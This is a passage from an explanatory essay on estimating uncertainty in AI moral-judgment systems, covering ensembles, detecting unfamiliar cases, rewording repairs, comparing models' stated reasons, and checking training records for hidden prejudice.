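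Designers who train their own models can control familiarity more directly. They could train one ensemble on cases about letters but not medical records, and another on the reverse. Each test case about either topic would then be familiar to one ensemble and unfamiliar to the other, while its wording and human votes stayed the same. People outside the company cannot do this with most commercial language models, because they cannot remove a topic from the training data.

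A hundred matched sets would be a reasonable start. If the estimated effect of moral difficulty varied between sets with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average would be accurate to within about 0.03, just enough to distinguish an effect of 0.04 from zero. The designer should also report the AUROC separately for familiar and unfamiliar cases.

No well-known study seems to have run all four parts of this test on moral cases with several models, although a dedicated search might find one. Shaw and colleagues come closest, by testing clear and ambiguous scenarios with and without distractors. Their data and code are public, so other researchers could calculate how much the four models disagreed in each condition.

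Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on images in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, but with only three groups. They trained networks on clear and ambiguous handwritten digits, then showed them pictures of clothing. The entropy of a network's prediction separated clear digits from ambiguous ones but could be high or low for clothing. A measure of how closely an image resembled the training data separated clothing from digits, but not ambiguous digits from clear ones. The clothing could not be split into clear and ambiguous groups because a picture of a shoe has no correct digit. Unfamiliar moral cases can be either clear or hard, and neither measure is designed to distinguish the two.

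### Repairs and their limits

Rewording a flagged case in plain language can show whether the wording caused the disagreement, but it can also drop an important fact. For example, a model that simplifies "without delegated access rights" might omit that nobody gave permission.

Rewording a question can also leave an ambiguity hidden, because one model's rewordings may all keep the same reading. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models often choose one reading of an incomplete question and answer it consistently, so their uncertainty is lower on these questions than on ones they get wrong. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) adds different clarifications to the question instead of rewording it, then measures how much the answers change.

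Irrelevant details are harder to deal with. When Shaw and colleagues told models to ignore them, their effect did not consistently shrink, and for Gemma and Llama it grew. Turning on reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. In one example, Qwen's reasoning suggested that an untidy roommate in the unrelated story might have put the user in a bad mood. Shaw and colleagues propose collecting the facts in a separate step and cutting the prompt down to the core of the case. This seems promising, but deciding which facts are relevant can itself be a moral judgment.

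A separate unfamiliarity score would let the system use different thresholds for familiar and unfamiliar cases. With the invented scores, the thresholds could be about 0.065 and 0.325 instead of 0.2 for all cases. This would help only if scores varied little within each cell. *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (2022) goes further and sorts flagged images into groups, including unfamiliar images and images on the border between two digits.

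Such scores usually measure distance using the features a network has learned, which may not include the feature that makes a case new. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its features could be used to detect pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 54%, barely better than guessing, because the training hadn't required features that distinguish dogs from cats. Similarly, a moral classifier that has learned only about harm may treat the dead writer's letters as familiar because it places them among ordinary harmless cases. Selecting better features helped in the image tests, but it required examples of the unfamiliar images, and features chosen for one collection could make detection worse on another.

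The system can also compare the models' reasons. *DiscoUQ* (2026) analyses the content of disagreements between language models as well as the number of votes on each side. If one model bases its answer on harm and another on permission, a reviewer will recognise a moral disagreement. If one has misunderstood "logical extraction", the reviewer can correct the misunderstanding and close the case. Comparing reasons may be the most useful way to reduce false alarms, because it looks for differences that are relevant to the decision.

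The stated reasons may not have produced the verdict, however, so a designer should check them by changing the case. If a model's verdict is that reading the messages is wrong, and its stated reason is that the flatmate gave no permission, the designer can add permission and leave everything else the same. If the verdict doesn't change, the lack of permission probably wasn't the deciding factor.

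None of these repairs would reliably uncover the approval of husbands opening their wives' letters, since the models agree about it and the wording is ordinary. A different check might, because the same records probably condemn reading another adult's letters without permission in almost every other situation. The designer could train a model on the other 9,500 judgments and test it on the 500 about wives. If the model returned "wrong" for most of them, people could consider whether anything justifies treating wives differently. The check would also flag reasonable exceptions, such as parents opening a toddler's mail, and it would find nothing if the same prejudice ran through all the records.
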